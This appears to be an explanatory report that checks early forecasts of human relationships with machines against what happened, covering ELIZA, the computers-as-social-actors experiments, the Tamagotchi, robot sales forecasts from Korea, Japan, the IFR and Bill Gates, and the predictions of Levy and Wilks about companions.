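# How well early forecasts of human relationships with machines held up

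## Social responses to machines before 2000

Forecasts of human relationships with machines concern whether people will take artificial systems as companions, confidants or partners, and what form those systems will have. Between 1999 and 2011, governments, robot makers, futurists and researchers published many such forecasts, most of which described physical robots that would share people's homes. As of late 2026, many people confide in chatbots on their phones, while the market for companion robots remains small.

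The forecasters had evidence to draw on, because by 2000 researchers had known for more than thirty years that people readily treat machines as if they were human. The best-known cases did not involve robots.

### Terms

People use "robot" and "bot" loosely in everyday speech, so a forecast about one can look right or wrong because of what happened to the other. This report uses the terms below to distinguish them.

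| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social robot | A physical machine that its makers build to interact with people through speech, gesture, expression or touch | Pepper, the humanoid that SoftBank put in its Japanese shops in 2014 |
| Companion robot | A social robot that its maker sells mainly for company or comfort, not for chores | AIBO, Sony's robot dog of 1999 |
| Software companion | A program without a body of its own that people use for company, emotional support or romance | Replika, an app that gives each user a continuing character to talk to |
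| General chatbot | A conversational AI that its developer sells for many purposes, of which company is one | ChatGPT |
| Language model | A program that learns from large amounts of text to continue it, which is what lets current chatbots converse | The GPT models behind ChatGPT |
| Form factor | The physical shape in which a capability reaches its user, such as a phone app, toy or robot | A smart speaker on a kitchen shelf |
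| Embodiment | Having a physical body in the same room as the user | AIBO has it; Replika on a phone does not |

The two software categories overlap in practice, since the same person may tell ChatGPT about a divorce and also ask it for a spreadsheet formula.

### Response, attachment and continued use

Forecasters often treated three different claims as one. The first is that people respond socially to a machine, often within minutes, by being polite to it, confiding in it or taking offence at it. The second is that people form an attachment to a particular machine that lasts for weeks or years, so that an identical replacement would not do. The third, which a market forecast depends on, is that people buy the machine and keep using it.

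People can respond socially to a machine, become attached to it or keep using it, and each can happen without the others. A traveller may thank a ticket machine and then forget it. A child may love a toy that no longer sells by the following Christmas, and most households keep a washing machine for years without any feeling for it. Each also requires different evidence. An hour in a laboratory is enough to show a social response, but showing attachment requires studying the same people repeatedly, and showing continued use requires records of who still uses the machine long after buying it.

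### ELIZA and its users

The oldest famous case is ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a distant mainframe, and the typewriter printed a reply. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained fully how the program worked and said he aimed to remove its magic.

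ELIZA worked from a script, a list of keywords with sentence patterns and reply templates attached to each. It had no grammar and almost no knowledge of the world. If the user types "You are very helpful," the program scans the sentence from left to right, finds the keyword "you" and swaps the first and second person, which gives "I are very helpful." It then tries the patterns under "you" in order. One requires the words "I remind you of" and fails. The next is (0 I are 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words. It matches and splits the sentence into four parts: an empty part, "I", "are", and "very helpful". Its template is "What makes you think I am 4", where 4 stands for the fourth part, so the typewriter prints "What makes you think I am very helpful". A counter then advances, and the next sentence of the same shape gets a different template if the script has one.

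None of this depends on the meaning of "helpful". Two refinements made the program's replies seem more intelligent. First, it ranked keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who complain about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so "I know everybody laughed at me" could lead the program to ask who in particular. Second, it saved some sentences containing "my" to use when it found no keyword. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a user mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come there. Twelve entries later she types the single word "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has to do with the boyfriend, which seems insightful. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that all the other replies in the conversation answered only the sentence just before them, and that the reader supplied any further continuity.

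ELIZA's lines in the published conversation are genuine, or very nearly so. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team got the original code running again and, with the 1966 script, reproduced the dialogue except in two places. The user's lines are less certain to be authentic. In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) compared the surviving versions and found that somebody had tidied the text before publication. In a draft from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version it is her mother. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations.

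Weizenbaum's most effective choice was to have his main script, DOCTOR, imitate a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back as questions. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. Users made the same assumption about DOCTOR, and so attributed to the program an understanding it lacked.

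Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA, his conversational program, was not human. His secretary had watched him build it and knew what it was, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum told this story in 1967 as a sign of the program's success. By then he had heard from psychiatrists who wanted to go further, including Kenneth Colby, who proposed using conversational programs with real patients. Weizenbaum expected technical problems to delay this for a very long time.

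Weizenbaum's tone later changed. In a 1976 book, which Berry and Ciston quote, he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a computer with understanding is now called the ELIZA effect, after his program.

The ELIZA story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Weizenbaum told new users to imagine a problem and play the part of a patient throughout, and he noted how quickly the replies got worse when they stopped, so some of the apparent intimacy may have been acting. *Social Interaction with Computers* (Pruijt, 2006) describes the evidence in the literature on ELIZA's effect on users as anecdotal. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), Weizenbaum meant the program as a platform for experiments on how people interpret and misinterpret a machine, but he never ran them. A group at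 Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study two-person communication, but the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, whose interest in its users was closest to Weizenbaum's, never published his work on the subject. ELIZA therefore provides a vivid example of a social response lasting a few minutes, but no figure for how common such responses were.

### Politeness to a computer

Controlled experiments came in the 1990s from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. They took a finding from social psychology about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) drew on thirty-five such studies to argue that people respond to media as they respond to real life.

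Their politeness experiment started from the familiar rule that people give kinder answers about someone when that person asks the questions than when a third party does. Twenty-two people came to the laboratory one at a time and used a black-and-white computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer presented twenty facts about American life, tested the participant, scored the answers, and displayed a message saying that the computer had done a great job. Half of the participants then rated its performance on that same machine, while the other half answered identical questions on a second computer across the room.

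Participants who answered on the same machine gave more positive ratings on twenty of the questionnaire's twenty-two adjectives, and their answers varied less, as would be expected if they were being polite. When told of the prediction afterwards, every participant said they would never adjust a rating to be polite to a computer.

Reeves and Nass had chosen people who used computers daily, some of whom wrote programs, so naivety is a poor explanation. None of the participants reported thinking of a programmer, which counts against the better objection that they were being polite to one. Those who used two computers also assumed that the same person had programmed both, so politeness to that person would have given them no reason to be franker on the second. The same gap appeared when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney,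 1999) reported the pattern in two studies of thirty people each, one with text and one with a voice.

Reeves and Nass had expected that speech might make people more polite to computers, but it made no difference. They concluded that people need very little prompting to respond socially. By 1996, experiments had shown that plain text on a screen was enough. None of these experiments used a robot, so they cannot show that a body adds nothing.

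Later evidence casts doubt on the claim that everyone responds to machines this way. Reeves and Nass held that the response is universal and automatic because the human brain evolved in a world where anything that acted socially was a person. If so, the response should not have changed in thirty years. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating the politeness experiment as closely as possible with 132 people. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the research programme's other name.) In the original, published in 1994, people who answered on the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, and those who answered on another gave 4.5. In the replication, both groups averaged 5.7.

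Heyselaar suspects a novelty effect, in which people react strongly to a new device and then less as it becomes familiar. A computer that praised itself was strange in the early 1990s and is ordinary now. This explanation is plausible, but the replication did not test it. The original study had only ten people in each group, and samples that small can exaggerate an effect. Heyselaar also suggests that today's participants may have been polite to both computers because they assume all computers share their data. The second group's score is close to the "polite" score in the original, but a comparison between students in two countries three decades apart is weak evidence.

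To a forecaster in 1999, social response to machines looked like one of the safer published findings in the field. But the finding covered only single sessions. Participants in the politeness studies did not live with the computer or pay for it, and they had no occasion to miss it.

### The Tamagotchi

In 1996 the Japanese company Bandai released the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet made of a few pixels in a small plastic case. It cried for attention and died if its owner ignored it. Japanese versions then displayed a tombstone, while American children learned that the creature had returned to its home planet. ELIZA had prompted people to talk about themselves, but Tamagotchi owners lived with the creature and had to look after it every day.

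Within weeks of the Tamagotchi's American launch, some parents were alarmed by their children's tears and low spirits when the virtual pet died. Smithsonian Magazine's *Keeping Tamagotchi Alive* quotes Andrew Cohen, a psychologist at a Manhattan school, who told the New York Times in 1997 that the toy produced "a real sense of loss" and that the consequences for children were too high. A scholar the magazine interviewed does not doubt that the grief was real but is less worried about it, since play can include grief like any other emotion.

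Vice's *The Tamagotchi Cemetery* describes the most telling case. In 1997 a girl named Danielle Perren buried her Tamagotchi in a tiny wooden coffin in a field in Cornwall. She could have reset it and had a new creature at once, but she did not want to, because "it would be like a different thing". This was attachment in the strict sense, to one individual creature rather than to the product, and it was far more than anyone had shown for ELIZA or for the computers in the politeness studies.

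These reports don't show how many owners felt as she did, because journalists looked for funerals and had little reason to write about a child who left the toy in a drawer after two weeks. The same selection applies to the adults in Mental Floss' *A Brief History of the Tamagotchi*, such as the Japanese businessmen who cancelled meetings to tend their pets. The reports establish that some people became attached to a very crude machine, but not how long their attachment lasted.

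Early sales of the Tamagotchi are very well documented. The toy reached American shops in May 1997 at $15 to $18. According to Mental Floss, F.A.O. Schwarz sold 30,000 in three days, and the shopping channel QVC sold 6,000 in five minutes. But these figures cover the first days of a craze, when a novelty effect is strongest, and don't show how many buyers were still feeding their virtual pets in August.

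When Sony started selling AIBO in 1999, and writers such as Sherry Turkle and David Levy began to ask what people would come to feel for such machines, there was good early evidence that people responded socially to machines. There were also a handful of striking cases of attachment, but almost no evidence of continued use. The one mass-market success among the precedents was a cheap toy that fitted in a pocket, which is a weak basis for predicting that households would buy a robot and still be using it years later.

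## How many robots governments and industry expected in homes

Between 2001 and 2007, ministries and trade bodies forecast that ordinary households would buy robots in large numbers. Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, collected three of these forecasts in his Scientific American article *A Robot in Every Home* (2007). The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, estimated that about two million personal robots were in use in 2004 and expected another seven million by 2008. South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to put a robot in every home in the country by 2013. The Japan Robot Association predicted that the personal robot industry would be worth more than $50 billion a year worldwide by 2025, up from about $5 billion.

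The Korean and Japanese forecasts differ from the ministry's and the association's own statements. None of the three forecasts was about companionship. In the trade statistics, a "personal robot" was any robot for private use, and most were vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and toys.

### Gates's reasoning

Gates compared robotics with the computer industry of the mid-1970s, when he and Paul Allen founded Microsoft. He likened factory robots to mainframes, and robot toys and vacuum cleaners to the niche products that hobbyists bought at the time. Robot makers, like early computer makers, lacked a common base of software. Almost no code for one robot worked on another, so each new project started from scratch. Microsoft BASIC had solved that problem for early personal computers (PCs). Gates's forecast also promoted a new product, Microsoft Robotics Studio, which he hoped would do the same for robots.

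His second argument was that the hardware was getting cheaper. A megahertz of processing power had cost more than $7,000 in 1970 and by then cost pennies. Laser range finders, which robots use to measure distance, had fallen from about $10,000 to about $2,000 in a few years. Robots were also performing better. In 2004 the best entrant in the US military's race for driverless vehicles broke down after 7.4 miles of a 142-mile desert course, and a year later five vehicles covered the full distance.

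Gates also thought a robot could be cheap if it did little of its own computing. He proposed making household robots peripherals of the home PC, like printers. The robot would carry sensors, motors and a wireless link, while the PC handled demanding work such as recognising objects and planning a route. Robotics Studio supported this by letting each part of a program run as a separate process, on the robot or on another computer. It also addressed a common fault in simple robot programs, which repeatedly read every sensor, process the data and then move the motors. A robot running such a loop can fall down the stairs while its program is still processing old readings.

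Gates expected most of these machines to look nothing like the humanoids of science fiction, and thought people probably would not call them robots. He mentioned companionship only briefly, writing that robots would quite likely provide old people with physical assistance "and even companionship".

In his list of unsolved problems, Gates noted that programs could already identify spoken words quite well, but that building machines that understand words in context was "a far greater challenge." Machines need this ability to hold a conversation, so the problem is more directly relevant to companionship than anything else in the article. Gates treated it as one of many obstacles to a useful robot, along with telling an open door from a window. He did not discuss what people might do with a machine that understood them but had no body.

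A year later, in Scientific American's *CES Special* (2008), Gates said he would not change a thing in the article. But he conceded that no single application yet made everybody want a robot, except perhaps, in a small way, iRobot's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. He called getting a robot to clean up an apartment "really a tough problem" and warned that robots might not follow the same path as the PC. His comparison with the PC gave a reason to think that a mass market was possible, but it could not show when one would arrive, and all the dates in his article came from other people.

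### Seven million more by 2008

The IFR produced its figures with the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005) reported that about 1.2 million domestic robots, nearly all of them vacuum cleaners, and more than 900,000 entertainment robots, a class that included toys, had been sold by the end of 2004. It projected sales of another 4.5 million domestic and 2.5 million entertainment robots from 2005 to 2008, which together make up the seven million in Gates's article.

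IFR's *Executive Summary of World Robotics 2009* (2009) put total sales up to the end of 2008 at about 4.4 million domestic and 2.8 million entertainment robots. Subtracting the earlier totals leaves 3.2 million and 1.9 million for the four years. Together, these sales came to about 5.1 million robots, or 73 per cent of the predicted seven million.

The previous year's forecast was off by a similar margin. UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (2004) reported that about 610,000 robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers were in use at the end of 2003, and that more than four million could be added by the end of 2007. According to later sales figures, about 2.8 million were added.

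These forecasts were respectable for a product that had been on the market for only a few years. They were too high by a similar margin each time, but demand was growing. In 2008, as the financial crisis spread, households bought 940,000 robot vacuum cleaners, almost 50 per cent more than in 2007.

The dollar values are less reliable. UNECE valued the 2.5 million entertainment robots at over $4.4 billion, or about $1,760 each, but described most of them as very low-cost. Even with that generous figure, its forecast for all personal robots totaled $7.4 billion over four years, or less than $2 billion a year, while Gates put the industry at about $5 billion a year.

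### A robot in every Korean home

Sources disagree about when South Korea aimed to have a robot in every household. The date with the clearest official backing is 2020, which Chin Dae-je, the minister of information and communication, gave to the Korean press in October 2005. We Make Money Not Art's blog post *In 2020, every Korean household will have a robot* relayed his remarks. Onishi (2006), in the New York Times article *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home*, reported that the ministry expected to reach the target between 2015 and 2020. In the same article, Oh Sang Rok, manager of the ministry's robot project, said his personal goal was 2010. Later reports, including the South China Morning Post's *I, robot* in 2007, again gave 2020.

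Gates or his source may have confused two targets when giving the date as 2013, because Oh had also told Onishi that South Korea aimed to rank third in the world in robotics by that year. If so, Gates gave a deadline seven years earlier than the minister's.

The ministry called the planned machine a "ubiquitous robotic companion", though most of its duties were chores and errands. According to We Make Money Not Art, the robots would clean rooms, watch over the home, read to children and order pizza. They would cost between $1,000 and $2,000. Chin said they could be that cheap because most of their software would be outside the machine. The robots would get their sensing and processing programs over the country's fast broadband network, much as Gates wanted robots to use the home PC.

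Some of the prototypes were social robots. Yujin Robot's Jupiter stood two feet tall, with a monitor in its chest and eyes that changed shape to imitate emotions. It recognised faces and voices, and it recited a nursery rhyme and danced for Onishi. The South China Morning Post put the price of Yujin's iRobi-Q at around two million won. That robot offered karaoke, recipes and English lessons, and its camera let owners check on their homes remotely.

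The ministry tested its robots in late 2005 by placing three types in 64 randomly selected households and two post offices. Oh called the results mixed and planned to move on to 650 households in October 2006. By July the plan had grown. UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) described a trial that autumn in about 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens. The robots would do much of their processing over the internet, so the ministry could monitor them and look for bugs. The mixed results led the ministry to expand the trial, but it kept its target for the whole country.

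Its confidence came partly from the spread of broadband, which the government had helped bring to 72 per cent of households in about five years. But people already had uses for the internet before broadband arrived. Kim Mun Sang, who directed a large robotics project run by government and industry, told Onishi that the robots still needed a "killer app", a use attractive enough to make people buy one. He thought conditions would not be right for another five to ten years. Gates said much the same about robots in general two years later.

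South Korea did not get a robot into every home by 2020. That target was almost certain to fail if taken literally, since hardly any appliance reaches every household. Early sales were also low. Samsung had sold about 3,000 of its robot vacuum cleaners in Korea by 2007, and Yujin had sold about 100 prototypes of its networked robots by the spring of 2006, mostly to universities and research institutes. It is harder to establish how far short the country fell, because the IFR's summaries give worldwide sales and not the share of Korean homes with a robot.

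### Japan's $50 billion

The Japanese forecast is older than Gates's article suggests. It comes from the Japan Robot Association's *Summary Report on Technology Strategy for Creating a “Robot Society”* (2001), which predicted the size of five markets. The report forecast that the market for home robots would reach ¥1.5 trillion a year by 2010 and ¥4.1 trillion by 2025, more than half of the total of about ¥8 trillion. The other four markets were factories, medicine and welfare, public services such as disaster response, and the bio-industries.

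The association was arguing for government support, so it had a reason to predict a large market. It also knew that earlier forecasts had failed, and wrote that Japanese companies distrusted robotics research because the markets they had expected never appeared. It rated Japan, the United States and Europe all uncompetitive in household robots, but still expected the home to become the largest robot market.

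Komatsu (2004), in *Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology*, a review for a Japanese government research institute, repeated the forecast of ¥1.5 trillion by 2010 and reported that Japan was producing home robots worth ¥5 billion a year. To meet the forecast, output would have to grow 300-fold, more than doubling every year for seven years.

Gates's version does not match the original forecast. The original was $34 billion for home robots in 2025 and about $67 billion for all robots, at the exchange rate when he wrote of about ¥120 to the dollar. His starting figure is also far too high for personal robots, but it is close to the output of Japan's whole robot industry. Japan Spotlight's *RT Revolution to Vault Japan onto Higher Plane* (2007) gives shipments of ¥689 billion in 2005, a little under $6 billion, and nearly all of those robots went to factories. Gates, or whoever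 supplied the numbers, probably treated a forecast for all Japanese robots as one for personal robots worldwide.

The prediction can still be tested as a growth rate. Tenfold growth from 2006 to 2025 implied roughly 13 per cent a year. The actual rate depends on which industry and which starting figure one uses.

| Measure | Start | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast as Gates gave it | $5 billion | $50 billion | 13% |
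| Japan's robot industry | ¥689 billion (2005) | ¥945 billion | 1.6% |
| Domestic robots worldwide, from Gates's starting figure | $5 billion | about $19 billion | 7% |
| Domestic robots worldwide, from the UN's starting figure | just under $2 billion | about $19 billion | 13% |

The Japan Robot Association's forecast for the country's robot industry was far too high. Its annual report, *2025年度 事業報告書* (2026), puts production in 2025 at ¥945.2 billion, about an eighth of the ¥8 trillion it had predicted. That production was mainly factory robots, for which the association's forecast of ¥1.4 trillion was closest. The forecast for robots outside factories was much further off, at about ¥6.5 trillion by 2025. METI's *AIロボティクス検討会 参考資料* (2025), a briefing from Japan's economy ministry, values the world market for these service robots at ¥2.8 trillion in 2022. Japanese companies had 11.7 per cent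 of it, or about ¥330 billion.

The forecast looks better against worldwide figures for domestic robots. The data company Statista estimated that revenue from these robots was $13.5 billion in 2021 and would reach $22.8 billion in 2027, according to the chart site Voronoi. Steady growth between those two points gives about $19 billion for 2025. That is well under half of Gates's $50 billion, but if the market began at just under $2 billion, it grew almost exactly as fast as the forecast implied. The match is partly luck, because the UN's starting figure was itself a projection, used doubtful prices, and included toys that the later estimate leaves out. The safer conclusion is that growth was fast and that Gates's starting figure was much too high.

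Later forecasts of spending on personal robots were lower. Statista's *Global spending on personal robotics in 2005 and 2025* (2017) reproduces a Boston Consulting Group projection of $23 billion for 2025, close to the estimate above. But by 2017 the forecasters had seen twelve more years of sales and had to predict only eight years ahead.

Japanese officials were slower to adjust their forecasts. According to Dentsu-ho, a magazine from the advertising company Dentsu, a survey for the 2010 financial year put Japan's robot market at about ¥900 billion, compared with the roughly ¥3 trillion forecast in 2001. The survey projected another roughly tenfold rise, this time by 2035. Hu later reported in *Japan promoting service robots* that the economy ministry wanted the country to produce 9.4 million robots for health and medical care in 2025. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025)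 recorded worldwide sales of just under 16,700 medical robots and 536 robots for care at home in 2024.

### Innovation 25 and the home of 2025

In 2007 the Japanese government under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe adopted Innovation 25, a long-term strategy for science and society. To illustrate it for the public, the government described a day in 2025 in the life of an imaginary family, the Inobes, who live with one general-purpose robot that helps around the house. The story presented this as an ordinary home, but unlike the other forecasts, it gave no sales figure or share of households, so it can't be checked against a number.

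The date has passed, and that robot is still in the laboratory. According to JST, Japan's state science funding agency, researchers are teaching a household robot, Dry-AIREC, to handle laundry and to grasp objects of different shapes with four fingers. Gray (2026) reports that the team at Waseda University's AIREC laboratory is also still developing household and care robots. Full-size humanoids are the commercial robots most similar to the Inobes' robot. Makers sold about 7,000 of them worldwide in 2025, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), and intended them for commercial and professional work.

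The social part of the forecast has held up somewhat better. Gray describes a Japanese programme, Robot Friendly, that encourages businesses and public places to accommodate robots that people treat as family members. The programme shows that such households exist but not that they are common, whereas the excerpted scene in Innovation 25 was meant to be typical.

### Whether vacuum cleaners count

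A robot vacuum cleaner counts as a robot by the definitions of the time. METI still quotes the definition its robot policy committee used in 2006, which describes a robot as an intelligent machine system with sensors, a control system and a drive system. A vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around a room has all three, but a chatbot has no drive system. The UN and the IFR also listed vacuum cleaners in their forecasts, so anyone checking those forecasts has to count them.

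Counted that way, household robots became a mass market. The IFR reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, most of them for domestic tasks. That is nearly five times the total number of personal robots sold up to the end of 2008. The exact growth is uncertain because the IFR surveys a different set of suppliers each year, and it strongly discourages comparisons between its reports. Its 2026 report gives growth of 37 per cent, which implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the previous year's report gave 20.1 million, a difference too small to change the broad result.

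IFR found that robots for domestic tasks, such as cleaning, made up 97 per cent of consumer robot sales in 2024. IFR's *Contents WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) lists only two other consumer classes, one for social interaction and education and one for care at home. Together they account for about 600,000 robots.

| Type of robot | Forecast sales, 2005–2008 | Actual sales, 2005–2008 | Sales in 2024 |
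|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic tasks | 4.5 million | about 3.2 million | about 19.5 million |
| Entertainment and leisure (2005–2008); social interaction and education (2024) | 2.5 million | about 1.9 million | about 0.6 million |
| Care at home | no separate forecast | no separate figure | 536 |

Yearly sales of domestic robots rose from an average of about 800,000 in 2005–2008 to 19.5 million in 2024. Sales of entertainment robots averaged a little under 500,000 a year in the earlier period, not far below the 600,000 social and educational robots sold in 2024. This comparison is rough because the older class included many toys. The newer class also includes robots that are not companions, so 600,000 is closer to an upper limit on the companion robots in the IFR's count than to an estimate of them.

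Care robots also fell short of a more recent forecast. IFR's *31 million robots helping in households worldwide by 2019* recorded sales of 4,700 assistive robots for elderly and disabled people in 2015 and expected 37,500 more between 2016 and 2019, or over 9,000 a year. The 2024 figure of 536 home-care robots may cover a narrower class, but it shows no sign of the expected growth.

Komatsu had foreseen this split in January 2004, when the Roomba cost about $200 and some rival vacuum cleaners cost more than $1,000. He thought sales of pet robots such as Sony's AIBO depended on curiosity and rarity, so they would rise and fall with consumers' enthusiasm. He expected robot vacuum cleaners to spread steadily once households accepted them, because people bought them for their usefulness. He gave no figure for 2025, but his reasoning has held up better than the market forecast he reprinted.

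## What writers and researchers predicted about attachment, 1999–2011

Komatsu thought that sales of pet robots depended on curiosity, but other writers of the period expected people to confide in artificial companions, rely on them and, in some cases, marry them. Most gave no number of users and several gave no year, so their forecasts are harder to check than the sales forecasts. They also disagreed about whether the companions would be robots.

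### Kurzweil's automated personalities

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the earliest and broadest of these forecasts. In *The age of spiritual machines*, Kurzweil (1999) predicted that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with "automated personalities", using them as teachers, companions and lovers. An automated personality could run in a robot or on a screen, and the words "starting to" make the forecast easy to meet.

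Kurzweil based his predictions on computing power. He expected computers to surpass the human brain's memory and processing capacity by about 2020, and other human attributes soon afterwards. He thought that ten years later people would believe a machine that claimed to be conscious. Forecasters can use this kind of reasoning to estimate when machines will gain certain abilities, but not to explain why anyone would want a machine as a lover.

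### Levy on love and marriage with robots

David Levy, a British chess master who had moved into artificial intelligence, funded a project that won the 1997 Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges try to tell conversational programs from people. In his doctoral thesis, *Intimate relationships with artificial partners*, Levy (2007) argued that robots would become so humanlike that many people would fall in love with them, have sex with them and marry them. He drew on about 450 publications in fields from sexology to materials science, according to UPI's *Researcher* (2007). He published a popular version, *Love and Sex with Robots*, the same year.

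His best-known date is 2050. Smithsonian Magazine's *Married, With Glitches* quotes his forecast that Massachusetts would be the first jurisdiction to legalise marriage with robots, at around that time. The New Atlantis' *Till Malfunction Do Us Part*, a hostile review of the book, reports that he expected robots to have the full range of human emotions by 2025, plus some peculiar to robots. Gizmodo relayed a report that he expected people to be having sex with robots by 2012, but that date is second-hand and comes from a joking post.

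In a 2008 interview, Choi's *Humans Marrying Robots?*, Levy said that people would go on loving people, and that robots would mainly help those with a void in their emotional or sexual lives. His model for such a person was "Anthony", a student in *The Second Self*, a 1984 book by Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT. Anthony had tried having girlfriends but preferred computers, because he knew how to react to them. Levy dedicated his book to Anthony and everyone like him.

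Levy's argument began with the attachments people already had to pets and devices. He saw the Tamagotchi as an early sign of what people would feel for robots, according to BioEdge's *The next big thing after artificial intelligence*. Scientific American's *Not Tonight, Dear, I Have to Reboot* says he also cited a 2005 Stanford study in which people playing blackjack came to like and trust computer characters that seemed to care whether they won. The same article describes toddlers in San Diego who grew to accept QRIO, a two-foot humanoid robot that responded when they touched it. When its batteries ran out, they covered it with a blanket and told it "night night". These studies are evidence of liking and trust, which fall far short of an adult's love for a partner.

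Levy then pointed to couples who fell in love online, some of whom agreed to marry before they had met. He thought it was a very small step from a person in a chat room to a robot in the same chat room. "I think it doesn't matter what's on the other end of the line," he told Choi, because what counts is the user's experience. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because people who fall in love in a chat room believe they are talking to a person, and many hope to meet. It applies to machines only if users are deceived or do not mind talking to one.

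Levy thought people would not mind that a partner was a machine if it simulated a human being convincingly. They would fall in love with the simulation, he said, not with an algorithm. He recalled mistaking a waxwork at Madame Tussauds for a real person when he was ten. That illusion lasted a few seconds, but someone married to an android would have to live with knowing the truth for years. Levy's answer was that in 40 or 50 years, everyone of marriageable age would have grown up among electronic devices and would find android partners fairly normal.

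Levy ended his argument by discussing marriage law. A century earlier, he said, anyone who proposed that men might marry men would have been locked up, and about twelve American states still banned interracial marriage well into the twentieth century. These examples show that marriage law can change a great deal within a lifetime. But both reforms extended marriage to more pairs of consenting adults, whereas marriage to a robot would require the law to recognize a machine as a spouse.

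Very little of Levy's argument requires a robot. The blackjack characters were computer personalities, and the Tamagotchi was not a robot either. People in a chat room cannot see each other's bodies. A legislature willing to recognise marriage to a robot could presumably recognise marriage to a program. The waxwork example concerns physical appearance, but conversation can be simulated too, and Levy had worked on that himself. Only sex, which takes up the second half of the book, clearly requires a body.

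Levy made a separate forecast about software. He presented a paper at an Oxford workshop on artificial companions on 26 October 2007. In the published version, *Falling in love with a Companion*, Levy (2010) wrote that in the foreseeable future "significant numbers" of Anthonys and their female counterparts would fall in love with software companions. He gave no year, although he had given one in his forecast about marriage and robots. The software forecast follows more directly from his reasoning, because it does not depend on how fast anyone can build a lifelike body.

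The same Oxford workshop led to a book in which Dylan Evans attacked another of Levy's claims. Levy had argued that relationships with robots might satisfy people more than relationships with humans, mainly because buyers could specify exactly what they wanted. In *Wanting the impossible*, Evans (2010) replied that this reasoning fails for some of the behaviour people want from a partner. Levy had partly anticipated this problem, accepting that couples need some disagreement and proposing a "friction" setting that an owner could adjust, from mild differences to regular blazing rows. But an owner who has chosen how often the robot will refuse knows that the refusals are there to please him, which is not true of a partner who might leave.

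### Wilks and the companion on the internet

Yorick Wilks, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Sheffield, argued in *Artificial Companions as a New Kind of Interface to the Future Internet* (2006) that most people would soon be unable to cope with the amount of information online, especially information about themselves. He thought they would need help from a "persistent, personal, Internet agent", which he called a Companion, and that old people and children would need it first.

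The European Commission funded the idea through the COMPANIONS project, which Wilks coordinated. The project began in 2006 with a budget of €12.88 million and about fifteen partner organisations. In the *Companions Project Newsletter*, Wilks (2008) described the Companion's physical form as "relatively unimportant". It could be a head on a screen, a mobile phone or something easy to carry, like a handbag. He thought it mattered more that the Companion could talk with its owner over long periods. His favourite was a furry handbag that was warm, light and chatty. In *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, the 2010 book he edited from the Oxford workshop, Wilks defined Companions as software agents and "not robots".

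He also specified what would count as one. In *Is a Companion a distinctive kind of relationship with a machine?*, Wilks (2010) listed five features:

- It has no overriding task, so its conversation never has to end.
- It can keep up a conversation over a long period, ideally its owner's whole life.
- It belongs to one person, knows a great deal about that person and serves their interests.
- It forms some kind of relationship with its owner, and either of them can take the lead.
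- It has access to the internet, both for information and to do things such as booking a restaurant.

These conditions ruled out ELIZA and its descendants, which had almost no memory, and travel-booking systems, which stop when the user has a ticket. Wilks (2018) later applied the same test in *Making Information Personal*, classing the voice assistants Siri and Alexa as more sophisticated chatbots because they had no real knowledge of their owners and started again with each request.

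Wilks wanted a much more reserved relationship than Levy did. His half-serious model was a Victorian lady's paid companion, who was discreet, cheerful and well informed, and kept her emotions under control. He listed a Companion's looks as irrelevant. He thought the law might have to protect what people told a Companion, as it protects what they tell a priest or a doctor. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubted that anyone should confide in one, since a program would not know which secrets to keep from which relatives. Wilks thought this was easy to solve, because a programmer could store an instruction such as "Never tell this to Tommy" and the machine would be less likely than a person to forget it.

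Wilks also thought a Companion on the web might have to rely on typing for a while. Speech recognition that had learned one user's voice was already more than 90 per cent accurate, but phones did not have enough memory to run it with a large vocabulary, and using a remote server caused delays. He did not expect phone users to object to typing, because they already found typed chat "perfectly natural", and he thought speech would take over again once phones had more memory. He gave no year for these changes, though the description of the 2010 book called long-term computer Companions "a certainty in the coming years".

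### How the Senior Companion worked

The project's engineers built two prototypes in its first two years. One of them, the Senior Companion, was for old people and focused on their photographs. Wilks had noticed that many old people spend hours sorting through family pictures, and he saw this as an attempt to make sense of their lives. The program was supposed to draw out the stories behind the pictures and eventually arrange those stories into a biography.

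Wilks described the program's main parts in *Artificial Companions as dialogue agents*. If a user looks at a picture and says that it shows her sister Anna in Paris, speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. The program then uses information extraction, which searches text for particular kinds of fact, such as names, places and family relationships. It does not try to work out the grammar of the whole sentence. It stores each fact in a standard format called RDF as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "Anna", "is sister of", "user". This format allows simple inferences about people, such as that two sisters have the same parents.

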